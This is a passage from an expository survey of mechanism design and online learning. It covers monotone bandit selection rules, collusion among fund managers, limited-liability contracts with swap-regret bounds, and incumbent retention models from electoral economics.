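MonoBandit is monotone because the timing of trials does not depend on any manager's record. If a manager does better in one trial, his credit for that round goes up and all the other credits stay the same. In the earlier example, A's good first year led the endowment to hire A for the bad year. Under MonoBandit, A might still be hired for the bad year, but the return would count against A only if that round was a trial.

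The external regret has two parts. Suppose payoffs differ by at most 1. Each trial then loses at most 1, for a total of about $\varepsilon T$. In the other rounds, multiplicative weights would have regret of at most $\sqrt{T \log k}$ if the credits were of normal size, but they can be $k/\varepsilon$ times as large, and the regret grows in the same proportion. The sum is

$$\varepsilon T + \frac{k}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{T \log k}.$$

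The best $\varepsilon$ makes the two parts equal. This gives the bound

$$2\sqrt{k}\,(\log k)^{1/4}\,T^{3/4},$$

which is also the bound on policy regret.

With ten managers and a million rounds, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.12. Each manager gets about 12,000 trials, and each trial return counts about 81 times. The bound is 0.25 per round. With a hundred million rounds, the bound is 0.08.

An ordinary bandit rule such as EXP3 has regret of order $\sqrt{kT \log k}$. *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (2008) gives a middle case from online advertising, where a rule that gives advertisers no reason to lie about the value of a click has regret that grows faster with $T$, of order $(k \log k)^{1/3} T^{2/3}$. This bound assumes that the returns do not react to the rule's choices.

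| Regret bound, $k = 10$ | Per round, a million rounds | Per round, a hundred million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| MonoBandit, $2\sqrt{k}(\log k)^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Truthful advertising rule, $(k \log k)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 0.03 | 0.006 |
| Ordinary bandit rule, $\sqrt{kT \log k}$ | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

The last two rows leave out constant factors, but the differences are far too large for constants to explain. Part of MonoBandit's gap arises because its proof bounds every credit by its largest possible value, although most credits are zero. Using the variance of the credits instead gives the same algorithm a bound of order $(k \log k)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, with a different $\varepsilon$.

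These bounds are of little practical use to a real endowment. With ten managers, MonoBandit's bound on regret per round stays above 1, the most the endowment could lose in a round, until about 3,700 rounds have passed. That would take about 15 years if the endowment reviewed its managers every trading day, and 3,700 years if it reviewed them once a year. Actual regret may be much lower than the bound, but the result is mainly about the long run.

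### Why collusion does not contradict the result

MonoBandit has low external regret, so the collusion that Braverman and colleagues describe could defeat it too, but Collina and colleagues assume that managers play a non-responsive equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, managers cannot react to their rivals or to whom the principal hired. They therefore cannot hold back all payment until a rival pays, or adjust their payments to equalise their shares of the work.

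If managers react to each other, the policy-regret guarantee can fail. Suppose two identical managers have the contract that pays 0.1 plus 30% of the return. Each works at effort 0.2 and threatens to work at full effort for the rest of the game if the other ever returns more than 0.2. Each manager gains 0.14 per job, and the endowment keeps 0.04, less than the 0.11 it would get by appointing one of them permanently. The endowment still does better than it would with the index fund, so it keeps hiring them.

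If A breaks the agreement, B returns 1 whenever hired, and a rule with low regret soon gives B nearly all the work unless A returns almost as much. At full effort, A would receive 0.4 per job at a cost of 0.5, so it can gain only a small amount by breaking the agreement. The arrangement is therefore an approximate Nash equilibrium.

The contract makes such an arrangement less attractive to the managers. Two identical managers who share the work earn the most when both choose an effort of 0.3, because that maximises the gain from each job. If they colluded to do this, the endowment would still keep 0.11 per round. The skimming agents of Braverman and colleagues, who work without a contract, would leave the principal with almost nothing.

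The value of the guarantee depends on the contract. If the endowment paid a flat fee of 0.1, a manager with a permanent post would make no effort and return 0, and the endowment would lose 0.1 per round. A bound on policy regret against that benchmark would therefore guarantee very little. Under a contract that gives managers a share of the returns, they make some minimum effort even if the selection rule learns slowly. Hu and colleagues' video producers had no such minimum, and their effort fell towards zero.

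Including the index fund among its $k$ options gives the endowment a second lower bound on its total return, which holds however the managers behave. The total is at most $R(T)$ below what the index fund would have earned, because the external regret bound applies even when managers coordinate their returns.

### Stricter benchmarks and unknown costs

Policy regret compares the endowment's earnings only with those from permanent appointments, and a different way of choosing might earn much more. In the opening example, a principal who dismissed anyone returning less than 0.6 kept 0.32 per round, while a permanent appointment earned 0.11. An endowment that earned 0.11 per round would have no policy regret, even though it could have earned 0.21 more.

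Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, study a stricter measure that can count such losses. Their *repeated policy regret* compares a player with the best strategy in hindsight, including strategies that react to the history of play. Their example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player always does better in a single round by defecting. Two players who keep external regret low end up defecting and get 0.2 each per round. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, each gets 0.6. Tit-for-tat has high external regret in this game but low repeated policy regret.

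Liu and colleagues proved that the stricter measure, repeated policy regret, grows in proportion to $T$ in the worst case unless the players' strategies put limited weight on the distant past. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also limits memory, by assuming that the opponent responds only to the learner's last $m$ policies. Collina and colleagues place no limit on the managers' memory. Their guarantee relies instead on the managers' interests, the non-responsive equilibrium and a weaker benchmark.

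*Learning to Lead* (2025) uses a similar benchmark for a principal who learns how to steer one agent. The agent plans ahead, but the benchmark is the best the principal could achieve if the agent cared only about the current round. In the endowment's case, a manager with a permanent post does care only about the current round, because he cannot lose his job.

The endowment might also want to learn which contract to offer. In the running example, raising the manager's share from 30% to 50% would raise a permanent manager's effort to 0.5 and the endowment's earnings from 0.11 to 0.15 per round. Dütting and colleagues describe what is known about learning a contract by trial and error, where the principal sees only the result of the contract she offered. For linear contracts, the best possible regret over $T$ rounds is of order $T^{2/3}$. For contracts that can set a separate payment for each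 of $m$ outcomes, no algorithm can do better than order $T^{1-1/(m+2)}$. With ten outcomes and a million rounds, ignoring constants, this is a regret of about 0.32 per round, compared with 0.01 for linear contracts.

Those results concern a principal who chooses a contract, not an agent. If an endowment tried to learn the best contract and the best manager at the same time, each change in the share would change the managers' effort, so the endowment could not compare returns from before and after the change.

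Collina and colleagues also assume that every manager knows all the managers' costs of effort from the start. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) drops this assumption in a different market, where a user buys answers from competing language model providers through a procurement auction. The providers learn only from experience what their own models cost to run on the user's task, so their bids change over time even if they never try to mislead the user. Similarly, a new fund manager who underestimated the work involved might start with high effort and then cut back, and the endowment would see only the falling returns.

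## Fund managers who cannot be charged for losses

Few managers would sign a linear contract, because it makes them pay when they trail the index. Under limited liability, the endowment pays a manager his share of any gain but doesn't charge him for his share of any loss. This makes the contract easier to accept, but it also changes which investments he prefers.

### How forgiveness rewards gambling

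Suppose a manager gets 10% of the return and can choose between a careful portfolio and a gamble.

| | Careful portfolio | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Return | always 0.1 | 0.5 or −0.7, equally likely |
| Average return | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Manager's average pay, linear contract | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Manager's average pay, losses forgiven | 0.01 | 0.025 |

Under the linear contract, the manager picks the careful portfolio. If the endowment forgives losses, he gambles, because he gets 0.05 when the gamble succeeds and pays nothing when it fails. The endowment then loses 0.125 per round on average, including his pay.

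The endowment can remove most of this temptation by adding up the manager's returns and paying him once, at the end. Over 100 rounds, the careful portfolio earns him 1. The gamble's total return ends above zero only about 4% of the time, and it earns him 0.012 on average.

A manager who shares in gains but not losses would gamble even if he can't beat the index, because matching it earns him nothing. Chassang (2013), in *Calibrated Incentive Contracts, Supplementary Material*, simulates a manager who can hold a safe asset that returns 0 or pick one of two risky assets without knowing which is better. A risky pick loses 0.01 per day on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Over 1,000 days the expected loss is 10, but the standard deviation of the total is 63. A manager who gets 15% of any final gain and bears no loss can therefore expect to earn about 3.1 by gambling.

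A large debt also removes a manager's reason to work. If he is 20 behind with 100 rounds left and can return at most 0.1 per round, he will get nothing however hard he tries. A scheme without charges therefore has to stop managers from falling far behind.

### One manager with a running debt

Chassang's scheme does this for a single manager by changing how much of the fund he controls. Each round, the manager proposes an investment for the whole fund. The principal follows the proposal with only part of the money and leaves the rest in a default investment, such as the index fund. She also keeps two running figures.

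- **Excess pay**, $E$, is the total she has paid him minus his share $\alpha$ of the gains over the index on the money he controlled. It acts as his debt.
- **Forgone gain**, $F$, is the most she would have gained, over any stretch up to now, by following his proposals with the whole fund.

If $E$ is above zero, she pays him nothing. Otherwise she pays him $\alpha$ times any gain on his part of the fund in that round. His part of the fund in the next round is

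$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha F}{\alpha F + E},$$

and he controls the whole fund when $E$ is zero or less. Suppose $\alpha$ is 10%, she has overpaid him by 2, and the forgone gain is 20. He then controls half the fund. If further losses raise the excess pay to 6, he controls a quarter. If his proposals start doing well on paper, $F$ grows and he gets more of the fund back.

The formula balances the two figures so that each is at most of order $\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ rounds, whatever the returns. The manager's total pay is then close to his share of the gains he produced, and the investor misses few of the gains he could have produced.

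Chassang proves that the principal's average return per round is at least

$$(1-\eta)\, r_{\alpha_0} - \frac{m}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $r_{\alpha_0}$ is what she would get from a linear contract with share $\alpha_0$, and $\eta$ is a small number that she chooses. The constant $m$ does not depend on the market or on the manager's ability. In return, she has to offer a somewhat larger share, $\alpha_0 + \eta(1-\alpha_0)$, so that small errors in his pay do not change his decisions much. With $\alpha_0$ at 15% and $\eta$ at 0.1, the larger share is 23.5%. The guarantee also applies from any later point in the contract, so a manager who has had a terrible year still has a reason to work.

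In Chassang's simulations, the proposed contract must give the manager a larger share when the horizon is shorter. In one simulation, the manager can pay 7.5 for information that raises the expected gain over 1,000 days to 50. A 15% linear contract just covers this cost, but Chassang's contract needs a 30% share. Over 2,000 days, with twice the cost, 25% is enough.

In another simulation, the manager's proposals lost about 100 between days 400 and 1,000, but the principal lost only about 30 because she had reduced the part of the fund he managed. Chassang compares his contract with a *high-water mark* contract, which pays a share of gains only when the total passes its previous peak. After the same losses, the high-water mark contract gave the manager too little reason to buy new information, while Chassang's contract still gave him enough.

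Chassang also extends the scheme to several managers, who make proposals one after another. Each gets a share of the improvement over the previous proposal. If manager A's portfolio returns 0.2 and B then proposes one that returns 0.3, a 10% share gives A 0.02 and B 0.01. The principal sees every proposal, so she knows what each manager would have earned. An endowment that hires one manager at a time can't calculate what the others would have earned.

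### A tab for each manager

Collina and colleagues adapt the idea to this setting. The endowment opens a *tab* for each manager. Whenever it hires him, it adds $\alpha$ times his return, which may be negative, to the tab. It pays nobody until the last round, when it pays each manager whose tab is positive and forgives the rest.

| Manager | Returns when hired | Tab at 10% | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
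| A | 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.2, −0.5 | −0.03 | 0 |

A gets exactly what a linear contract would have paid him, and B gets 0.03 more, so forgiving debt distorts incentives only for managers who may end up in debt. In Chassang's scheme, the principal limits debt by reducing the manager's part of the fund. The endowment has to limit it by choosing whom to hire.

### Why low external regret is not enough

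Low external regret does not prevent large debts, because one manager's gains can offset another's losses. Suppose that over 300 rounds the endowment picks manager A, manager B and the index fund 100 times each. The table shows the total each option would have returned over each of these groups of 100 rounds.

| Rounds in which it chose | A | B | Index fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **50** | −50 | 0 |
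| B | −30 | **−20** | 0 |
| Index fund | −10 | −10 | **0** |
| All rounds | 10 | −80 | 0 |

The endowment earns 50 − 20 + 0 = 30. The best single option, A, would have earned 10, so external regret is −20. But B lost 20 in the rounds when the endowment hired him, and at 10% he ends with a debt of 2.

*Swap regret* compares the endowment's total with what it could have earned by replacing every choice of one option with another fixed option, separately for each option it chose. Here the best swap keeps A and the index fund and replaces B with the index fund. This would have earned 50, so swap regret is 20. In general, with $\phi$ standing for a rule that assigns a replacement to each option,

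$$S(T) = \max_{\phi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(i_1,\dots,i_{t-1},\phi(i_t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(i_1,\dots,i_t).$$

Swap regret is always at least as large as external regret, because external regret allows only swaps that replace every choice with the same option. Both measures hold the other managers' behaviour fixed.

*Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) traces the idea to Foster and Vohra's 1997 work on calibrated forecasting. It also points to games in which players have negative external regret even though each always picks an option that some other option beats, whatever the other players do.

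### Why no manager ends far in debt

Suppose the endowment's selection rule keeps swap regret to at most $S$ however the managers behave. For any manager $i$, let $R_i$ be his total return over the rounds in which the endowment hired him.

1. Consider the swap that replaces every hiring of $i$ with the index fund and leaves all other choices alone.
2. The index fund pays zero, so this swap would change the endowment's total by $-R_i$.
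3. No swap can improve the total by more than $S$, so $R_i$ is at least $-S$.
4. His tab is $\alpha R_i$, so it is at least $-\alpha S$.

In the example, B's debt of 2 is exactly 10% of the swap regret of 20. If the endowment measures regret by what it keeps after paying the managers, the limit on debt rises from 10% of $S$ to $\alpha S/(1-\alpha)$, or about 11% of $S$.

Forgiveness therefore changes incentives only slightly. Suppose the managers are in a non-responsive equilibrium under the linear contract and the endowment switches to tabs. A manager who keeps his strategy gets at least as much as before. A manager who changes his strategy gets at most $\alpha S$ more than the same change would have brought him under the linear contract, where it would not have raised his pay. So he can gain at most $\alpha S$ by changing. If $S$ is 5,000 over a million rounds and the manager's share is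 10%, that is 500, while a manager who works half the rounds at an average return of 0.1 earns 5,000.

The old equilibrium is still approximately an equilibrium, so the policy-regret guarantee carries over. The endowment earns almost as much as it would by permanently hiring the best manager under a linear contract, even though it never charges managers for losses.

This argument has a gap. The swap-regret bound limits a manager's tab on average, but the endowment forgives only the negative tabs. Suppose it hires a manager 10,000 times, and each return is 1 or −1 with equal probability. His tab is zero on average but negative about half the time, and the average amount forgiven is about 40. Collina and colleagues' proof treats the two averages as the same. In this example the difference grows only like the square root of the number of rounds, so it is negligible per round over many rounds.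 A rule that kept swap regret low in almost every run, and not just on average, would close the gap.

The argument depends mostly on the endowment's outside option, the index fund. Suppose the endowment had to hire either A or B in every round, and both always returned −0.2. Swapping one for the other would change nothing, so swap regret would be zero. Yet after a million rounds split equally between them, each manager would owe 10,000 and have no reason to make a small improvement. The index fund lets the endowment stop hiring managers who lose money. An outside option worth zero did not protect the principal against agents who skim returns, but here it limits every manager's debt.

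### Keeping the rule monotone

The selection rule must also be monotone, or competition might lower effort. The standard way to get low swap regret lacks this property. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes this method as a reduction, published by Blum and Mansour in 2007, that converts any rule with low external regret into one with low swap regret.

Blum and Mansour's algorithm runs a separate copy of a rule such as multiplicative weights for each option. Manager A's copy learns which option would have been best in the rounds when the endowment hired A, and the other copies do the same for their own options. Each copy recommends a probability for every option. The endowment then finds probabilities $p$ such that picking a copy according to $p$, and then an option according to that copy's recommendation, selects each option with its probability in $p$. After the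 round, each copy weights the returns by its own option's probability in $p$.

Collina and colleagues found a case in which raising one of an option's returns later made it less likely to be chosen. They ran the algorithm with full feedback. Option A returned 0.1 in each of the first 50 rounds and −1 in each of the next 50. B returned −1 and then 1 over the same periods, and C always returned 0. Raising A's first return from 0.1 to 2 raised its probability of being chosen in round 2 from 0.342 to 0.371. By round 100, however, the same change had lowered A's probability from 0.01151 to 0.01137. The first return changes $p$, and $p$ determines how much each copy learns from later rounds. The effect is tiny, but it invalidates the argument that more effort never loses a manager work.

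*From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) presents TreeSwap, an algorithm that avoids the problem by running copies at different speeds. With 1,000 rounds and three levels, it works as follows.

- The top level has one copy, which updates its recommendation every 100 rounds.
- The middle level updates every 10 rounds and starts afresh every 100.
- The bottom level updates every round and starts afresh every 10.

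Each update uses average returns since the last one, and in every round the endowment follows the average of the three recommendations. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and each copy comes within $\varepsilon$ per round of the best single option over its lifetime. The top level's recommendation is fixed for 100 rounds, so no swap can make it better than the best single option in that block. The middle level restarts at the beginning of the block and comes within $\varepsilon$ of that option. Swapping can therefore improve the top level by at most the middle level's lead over it, plus $\varepsilon$. Likewise, swapping can improve the middle level by at most the bottom level's lead over it, plus $\varepsilon$. Swapping can raise the bottom level's average return to at most 1.

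When the endowment adds up these three possible improvements, the returns of the middle and bottom levels cancel. The sum is at most $1 + 2\varepsilon$, and since each level has a weight of one third, swap regret is less than $1/3 + \varepsilon$ per round. With $d$ levels and $M$ updates per copy, swap regret is at most $1/d + \varepsilon$ per round after $M^d$ rounds.

Multiplicative weights is monotone, and averaging returns or recommendations preserves this, so TreeSwap is monotone too. Collina and colleagues note that the algorithm in Peng and Rubinstein's *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) is also monotone. Both algorithms need full feedback, so the endowment runs TreeSwap inside MonoBandit, which learns only from occasional random trials. Collina and colleagues prove that the combined rule is still monotone and still has low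 swap regret.

### How long the guarantee takes to apply

Collina and colleagues state only that total swap regret grows more slowly than $T$. Dagan and colleagues' bound gives a rate. Under full feedback, swap regret per round shrinks roughly like $\log\log T/\log T$, which is extremely slow. With ten options, payoffs that differ by at most 1, and multiplicative weights as the copies, TreeSwap needs about $10^{20}$ rounds to guarantee swap regret of 0.2 per round. Blum and Mansour's algorithm needs fewer than 600, ignoring constants. Dagan and colleagues designed TreeSwap for problems with enormous numbers of options, where it has the advantage that the number of rounds it needs depends only on the logarithm of the number of options.

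Random trials slow learning further. If the full-feedback rule has total swap regret $R(T)$, MonoBandit's bound with $k$ options is $2\sqrt{kT\,R(T)}$. With TreeSwap as that rule and ten options, the bound falls below 1 per round only when TreeSwap's regret is below 0.025 per round, which takes about $10^{245}$ rounds by TreeSwap's bound. The theorem therefore shows that a suitable rule exists but gives no usable guarantee for a real endowment.

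Other bandit rules have much lower swap regret. According to Slivkins, the best known bound is of order $k\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms, which is 0.01 per round for ten options and a million rounds. That bound assumes returns do not depend on the rule's choices. Dagan and colleagues give a bandit version of TreeSwap that needs fewer rounds than MonoBandit's conversion, but Collina and colleagues prove monotonicity only for their own conversion.

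A slow rate also weakens the prediction of how the managers will behave. The policy-regret guarantee covers managers who keep to an equilibrium of the linear contract, but with tabs each might gain up to $\alpha S$ by deviating. A larger $S$ gives them more reason to deviate, and the theorem does not cover the other approximate equilibria they might reach.

### Paying before the last round

Collina and colleagues point out another weakness, that the endowment may build up a large debt to its managers. If it reviews them once a year for thirty years, it makes its first payment in year thirty. Until then, the managers work without pay and risk never being paid.

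The endowment could instead pay a manager whenever his tab reaches a new high, and never collect anything back. Low swap regret over the whole game would not make this safe. Suppose a manager returns 0.5 in each of 100 rounds and then −0.5 in each of the next 100. His total is zero, so the endowment has no regret for hiring him instead of buying the index fund. He would get nothing from a single final payment, but with immediate payments he gets 5 and keeps it.

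Immediate payment would work if the rule had low swap regret from every round $t$ to the end. A manager's losses after his best moment would then be at most the swap regret on the remaining rounds, and the endowment would overpay him by at most $\alpha$ times that amount. Collina and colleagues knew of rules with this property, but none that were also monotone. As of November 2026, no published algorithm appears to have both properties.

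Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015) proved in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* that under bandit feedback no rule can have the stronger property of keeping regret low on every stretch relative to that stretch's length. A manager whom the endowment rarely hires may do very well for a short time, and the endowment could notice this only by trying him constantly. Immediate payment needs only that regret be small relative to the whole game.

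TreeSwap may already meet this weaker requirement under full feedback. Its swap regret bound depends only on how well each lower level does within a block, not on the top level's own regret, so it holds on any stretch of whole top-level blocks. A stretch that starts in the middle of a block adds at most one block, or a fraction $1/M$ of all rounds, which shrinks as $T$ grows. MonoBandit's random trials should preserve the property on average, by the same reasoning as for the whole game. A full proof would also have to account for luck, because a manager paid at every new high can profit from a lucky run even if his average return is zero.

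## Deciding when to replace an incumbent

A university appoints a dean for one term on a fixed salary and can renew the appointment once. It can't commit in advance to a renewal rule, so when the first term ends it will do whatever looks best from then on. Collina and colleagues' endowment could pay by results and commit to a rule, but the university can only keep the dean or appoint someone new.

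*Optimal Retention in Agency Problems* (Banks and Sundaram, 1998) analyses this situation with a principal who goes on hiring forever and agents who soon leave. In the version in Squintani's *Models of Elections*, each agent serves at most two terms of one round each. Agents differ in ability, which only they know. In each term the agent chooses an effort, and the principal sees only the return. After the first term she keeps the agent or hires a new one from the same pool. She cannot rehire an agent she has dismissed, so she cannot rotate work among people she already knows.

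Every agent has a natural effort, the level he would choose if nothing depended on it. More able agents have a higher natural effort and find it easier to work at any level above it.

### A two-round example

Duggan and Martinelli (2019), in *Electoral Accountability and Responsive Democracy*, solve a two-round version. Suppose half the agents in the pool are weak, with a natural effort of 1, and half are able, with a natural effort of 2. The return is the effort plus normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 1. Working $e$ above the natural level lowers the agent's payoff by $e^2$, and a second term raises it by 2.

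In the second round agents have no later decision to influence, so weak agents deliver 1 on average and able ones 2. A new agent would deliver 1.5 on average. The principal therefore keeps the incumbent if she thinks he is more likely to be able than weak.

In equilibrium, the principal keeps the incumbent if his first return is at least 1.85, halfway between the two types' average first-round returns. Each type's average is 0.5 from this cut-off, where a small increase in effort raises the chance of being kept by 0.352 per unit. Being kept is worth 2, so the marginal benefit of effort is 0.704. The marginal cost is $2e$, so both types choose $e = 0.352$.

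| | Weak agent | Able agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average return in the first term | 1.35 | 2.35 |
| Chance of reaching 1.85 | 31% | 69% |
| Average return in the second term | 1 | 2 |

The cut-off makes everyone work harder, but it still separates the types, because the weak agent starts from a lower level and catching up would take more effort than it is worth. Of the agents who pass, 69% are able. In their second term, those who pass as a group deliver 1.69 on average, which is less than in their first term but more than the 1.5 an untried agent would deliver.

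Recorded returns fall much more than effort does. Agents who pass average 2.75 in their first term and 1.69 afterwards. Lower effort accounts for only 0.35 of that drop. The other 0.70 is luck, since the principal keeps agents partly because they were lucky, and their luck does not carry over. If she attributed the whole drop to lower effort, she would overestimate the fall in effort threefold.

### Why a cut-off is an equilibrium

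Neither side can gain by departing from this arrangement. An agent who faces a cut-off can improve his chance of a second term only by raising his effort. Extra effort is less of a burden for able agents, and Squintani's assumptions also make a second term worth at least as much to them as to weak agents, so they work harder. If high returns become relatively more likely as effort rises, as they do with normally distributed luck, a higher return leads the principal to believe the agent is more able and to expect more from his second term. She therefore does best to keep him if his return is above some level and replace him if it is below.

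The principal keeps a successful agent because his success suggests better results in the future, not to reward his effort, which is already in the past when she decides. If all agents had the same ability, she would learn nothing from success and the arrangement would collapse. Suppose everyone's natural effort is 1.5 and newcomers work at 1.8 to keep their posts. A retained agent would go back to 1.5, so in a long-running relationship the principal would always prefer a newcomer. She would dismiss everybody, and newcomers who expected this would have no reason to work above 1.5. Squintani's notes show more generally that with identical agents, effort stays at its natural level in both terms, and the cut-off is either so low that everyone passes or so high that no one does.

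Some uncertainty about ability helps to motivate agents. Banks and Sundaram show that agents of any type are more productive in a mixed pool than in a pool of only their own type.

### How the pool of replacements sets the cut-off

In earlier sections, the outside option was a known payoff, such as the return on an index fund. A principal who must fill the post has no such option. If she keeps the incumbent, she gives up the chance to try a new agent.

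Espinosa and Ray (2022), in *Too Good To Be True?*, give a formula for the cut-off when the two types' average returns, $\theta_g$ for good agents and $\theta_b$ for bad ones, are fixed and luck has standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x^* = \frac{\theta_g + \theta_b}{2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\theta_g - \theta_b}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}\right).$$

Here $q$ is the probability, before any return, that the incumbent is good, and $p$ is the probability at which the principal is indifferent between keeping and replacing him. If replacements are as likely to be good as the incumbent was, the logarithm is zero and the cut-off is the midpoint. A better pool of replacements raises $p$ and therefore the cut-off.

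Suppose that in the two-round example 70% of the possible replacements are able, while the incumbent came from the old pool. The cut-off then rises from 1.85 to 2.47. It would rise to 2.70 if agents did not adjust their effort, but the weak agent now has little chance of passing and halves his extra effort to 0.17, while the able agent raises his slightly, to 0.40. This makes the types easier to tell apart, so the cut-off rises less. The principal gains 0.14 in the second round from the better replacements and loses 0.07 in the first, because the incumbent works less on average.

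### When the replacement also wants to be kept

The two-round example overstates the case for keeping an incumbent, because a newcomer appointed in the last round has no reason to work hard either. Banks and Sundaram's model has no last round, so every newcomer is trying to earn a second term. The principal has to compare an incumbent who has stopped trying with a newcomer who is about to start.

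Let $w$ be the average return per round, discounted for time, that she expects whenever she starts with a newcomer. Keeping the incumbent delays that start by one round, so she keeps him exactly when his expected second-term return is at least $w$.

Retained agents therefore do at least as well on average as newcomers. Every retained agent has an expected return of at least $w$, so their average is also at least $w$. Since $w$ is a weighted average of the returns from newcomers and retained agents, the newcomers' average must be at or below $w$. Newcomers work harder than they would in a second term, but the principal sets the threshold high enough that selecting better agents at least makes up for their lower effort.

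The table applies this to the same agents, with a principal who values each round at 90% of the one before. In the second column, 70% of the whole pool is able, so both incumbents and their replacements are better.

| | Half the pool able | 70% of the pool able |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 2.69 | 3.06 |
| Newcomer's average return | 1.75 | 1.92 |
| Share of newcomers she keeps | 22% | 16% |
| Retained agent's average return | 1.87 | 1.96 |
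| Average per round, $w$ | 1.77 | 1.93 |

When half the pool is able, the cut-off is 2.69, compared with 1.85 in the two-round example, because a hard-working newcomer is a better alternative than an idle one. The principal dismisses 62% of the able agents and, as in the trial of an agent of fixed quality, never learns which of the dismissed agents were able. Improving the pool raises average natural effort by 0.2 but $w$ by only 0.16, because the higher cut-off discourages both types.

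The example also shows how much uncertainty about ability can help. The mixed pool brings the principal 1.77 per round, while a pool in which everybody had a natural effort of 1.5, the mixed pool's average, would bring her 1.5. A pool of only able agents would bring her 2. Banks and Sundaram prove that mixing other types into such a pool cannot benefit the principal, except in some uninteresting cases.

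### What commitment would add

In the example, $w$ cannot exceed 2, however much agents want a second term, because it equals what she expects from an agent who only just passes, and no agent delivers more than 2 on average in his second term. Newcomers deliver at most $w$ on average, so their effort has the same limit. In *Term limits and bounds on policy responsiveness in dynamic elections*, Duggan (2017) proves that such a bound holds in a model of voters and politicians with a two-term limit, whatever the value of office and however patient the players are.

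The bound does not apply to a principal who can commit to a cut-off. Suppose a second term is worth 6 to the agent instead of 2, and the principal promises to keep anyone who returns at least 2.56. Both types then work 1.06 above their natural level. Newcomers return 2.56 on average, retained agents return 1.69, and the principal earns 2.29 per round. If she could not commit, she would break the promise. An agent who has just returned 2.56 is equally likely to be weak or able and would return 1.5 on average if kept, so she would rather have another newcomer. Agents who expect this will not work as hard.

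She is therefore more lenient when she can commit to a cut-off. Duggan finds the same for voters when politicians value office highly. Their cut-off is too demanding, and they would be better off if they could commit to a lower one. She gains little from commitment when a second term is worth only 2. The best cut-off she could commit to is about 2.1, which brings her 1.81 per round instead of 1.77.

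When there is no limit on terms, repeated interaction can partly substitute for commitment. *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard* (Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos, 2022) studies politicians who all have the same ability and can serve indefinitely. In each term the politician privately learns whether conditions are good or bad. Under bad conditions he fails whatever he does, and the voter can't tell that failure from one caused by idleness.

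If effort is costly or politicians are impatient, the voter's best equilibrium uses the whole record.

- A politician who fails in his first term loses office.
- Each success improves his standing, so that a later failure may cost him standing and not the job.
- After enough successes in a row, the voter re-elects him forever, and he stops working.

Judging a politician only on his latest term would work less well, because he would value office less if one stroke of bad luck could remove him from it. Effort again tends to fall with tenure, but here all politicians are equally able, so the reason to keep an incumbent is the promise of later security rather than selection for ability.

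The voter must be willing to keep a politician who does nothing. This is an equilibrium because reneging would lead to a worse one. In the worst equilibrium, no politician ever works and voters replace everyone. Acharya and colleagues also consider the case where voters would abandon an equilibrium once a uniformly better one was available. Careers then follow the same pattern, except that no politician becomes completely secure.

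They find that the pool of politicians matters here too. If some politicians always fail, the voter tries one after another until one succeeds, which proves that he is good. When good politicians are rare, dismissing a known good one means a long wait for another, so the voter loses more by carrying out a threat of dismissal.

### Voters who can only re-elect or dismiss

Elections are the main application of these models. The voter is the principal, the incumbent is the agent and the challenger comes from the pool. Banks and Sundaram had already studied elections in *Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard in a Repeated Elections Model* (1993), where politicians face no term limit. Duggan and Martinelli (2017), in *The Political Economy of Dynamic Elections*, place this work in a line of research that began with Barro in 1973 and Ferejohn in 1986.

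Elections can become worse at selecting able politicians when office is more valuable. In the two-round example with a second term worth 20, the cut-off rises to about 4.2. The able politician works at about 5, while the weak one gives up about one time in five and otherwise works nearly as hard. About 60% of re-elected politicians are then able, compared with 69% when a second term is worth 2. As the value of office grows without limit, both types almost always win re-election, so the election no longer screens out weak politicians.

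Retained agents rank above newcomers only if the principal always chooses the agent with the higher expected return. *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage* (Kartik and Van Weelden, 2018) adds chance to the vote, as when a candidate's appeal shifts for unrelated reasons. Even an incumbent whom voters expect to be worse than the challenger then has some chance of winning, and he will work to improve it. If office is valuable enough and effort benefits voters, every newcomer serves voters better than any second-term politician, even one they know to be good, so incumbents are at a disadvantage. If newcomers instead try to look good by pandering in ways that harm voters, incumbents have the advantage.

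Kartik and Van Weelden suggest that this could explain why incumbents do well in the United States but have little advantage, or even a disadvantage, in countries such as India, Brazil and Zambia, where the threat of losing office may do more to restrain corruption. They cite an estimate by Ferraz and Finan that Brazilian mayors misappropriate 27% less when they can run again. The differences between countries could also have other causes, such as how many incumbents retire and how parties work.

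*Electoral Accountability and Control in US Cities* estimates a model with hidden ability and hidden effort from mayoral elections in large cities with two-term limits. Mayors differ widely in performance, and elections improve policy more by inducing effort than by selecting better mayors. Effort also contributes more than selection in the example with half the pool able. The principal earns 0.27 more per round than she would by appointing strangers who worked at their natural level, with about 0.21 coming from newcomers' extra effort and 0.06 from keeping better agents.

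A cut-off also assumes that agents cannot choose how much luck affects their results. Espinosa and Ray drop this assumption. If the cut-off lies between the two types' average returns, a good agent wants as little luck as possible and a bad one wants as much as possible. For example, if the good agent's returns have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the bad agent's have mean 1 and standard deviation 2, a return of 5 almost certainly came from the bad agent. When agents can make their results precise enough, the return affects the decision in only one equilibrium. In that equilibrium, the principal keeps agents whose returns fall in a middle range and replaces those who do much worse or much better.

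## Sharing out work without enforceable pay for results

A university renews a successful dean's term because success suggests ability. A principal can also give out future work purely as a reward for past returns, even when those returns are not evidence of ability. Such rewards matter most to a principal who, unlike the endowment with its fund managers, has no enforceable way to pay for results.

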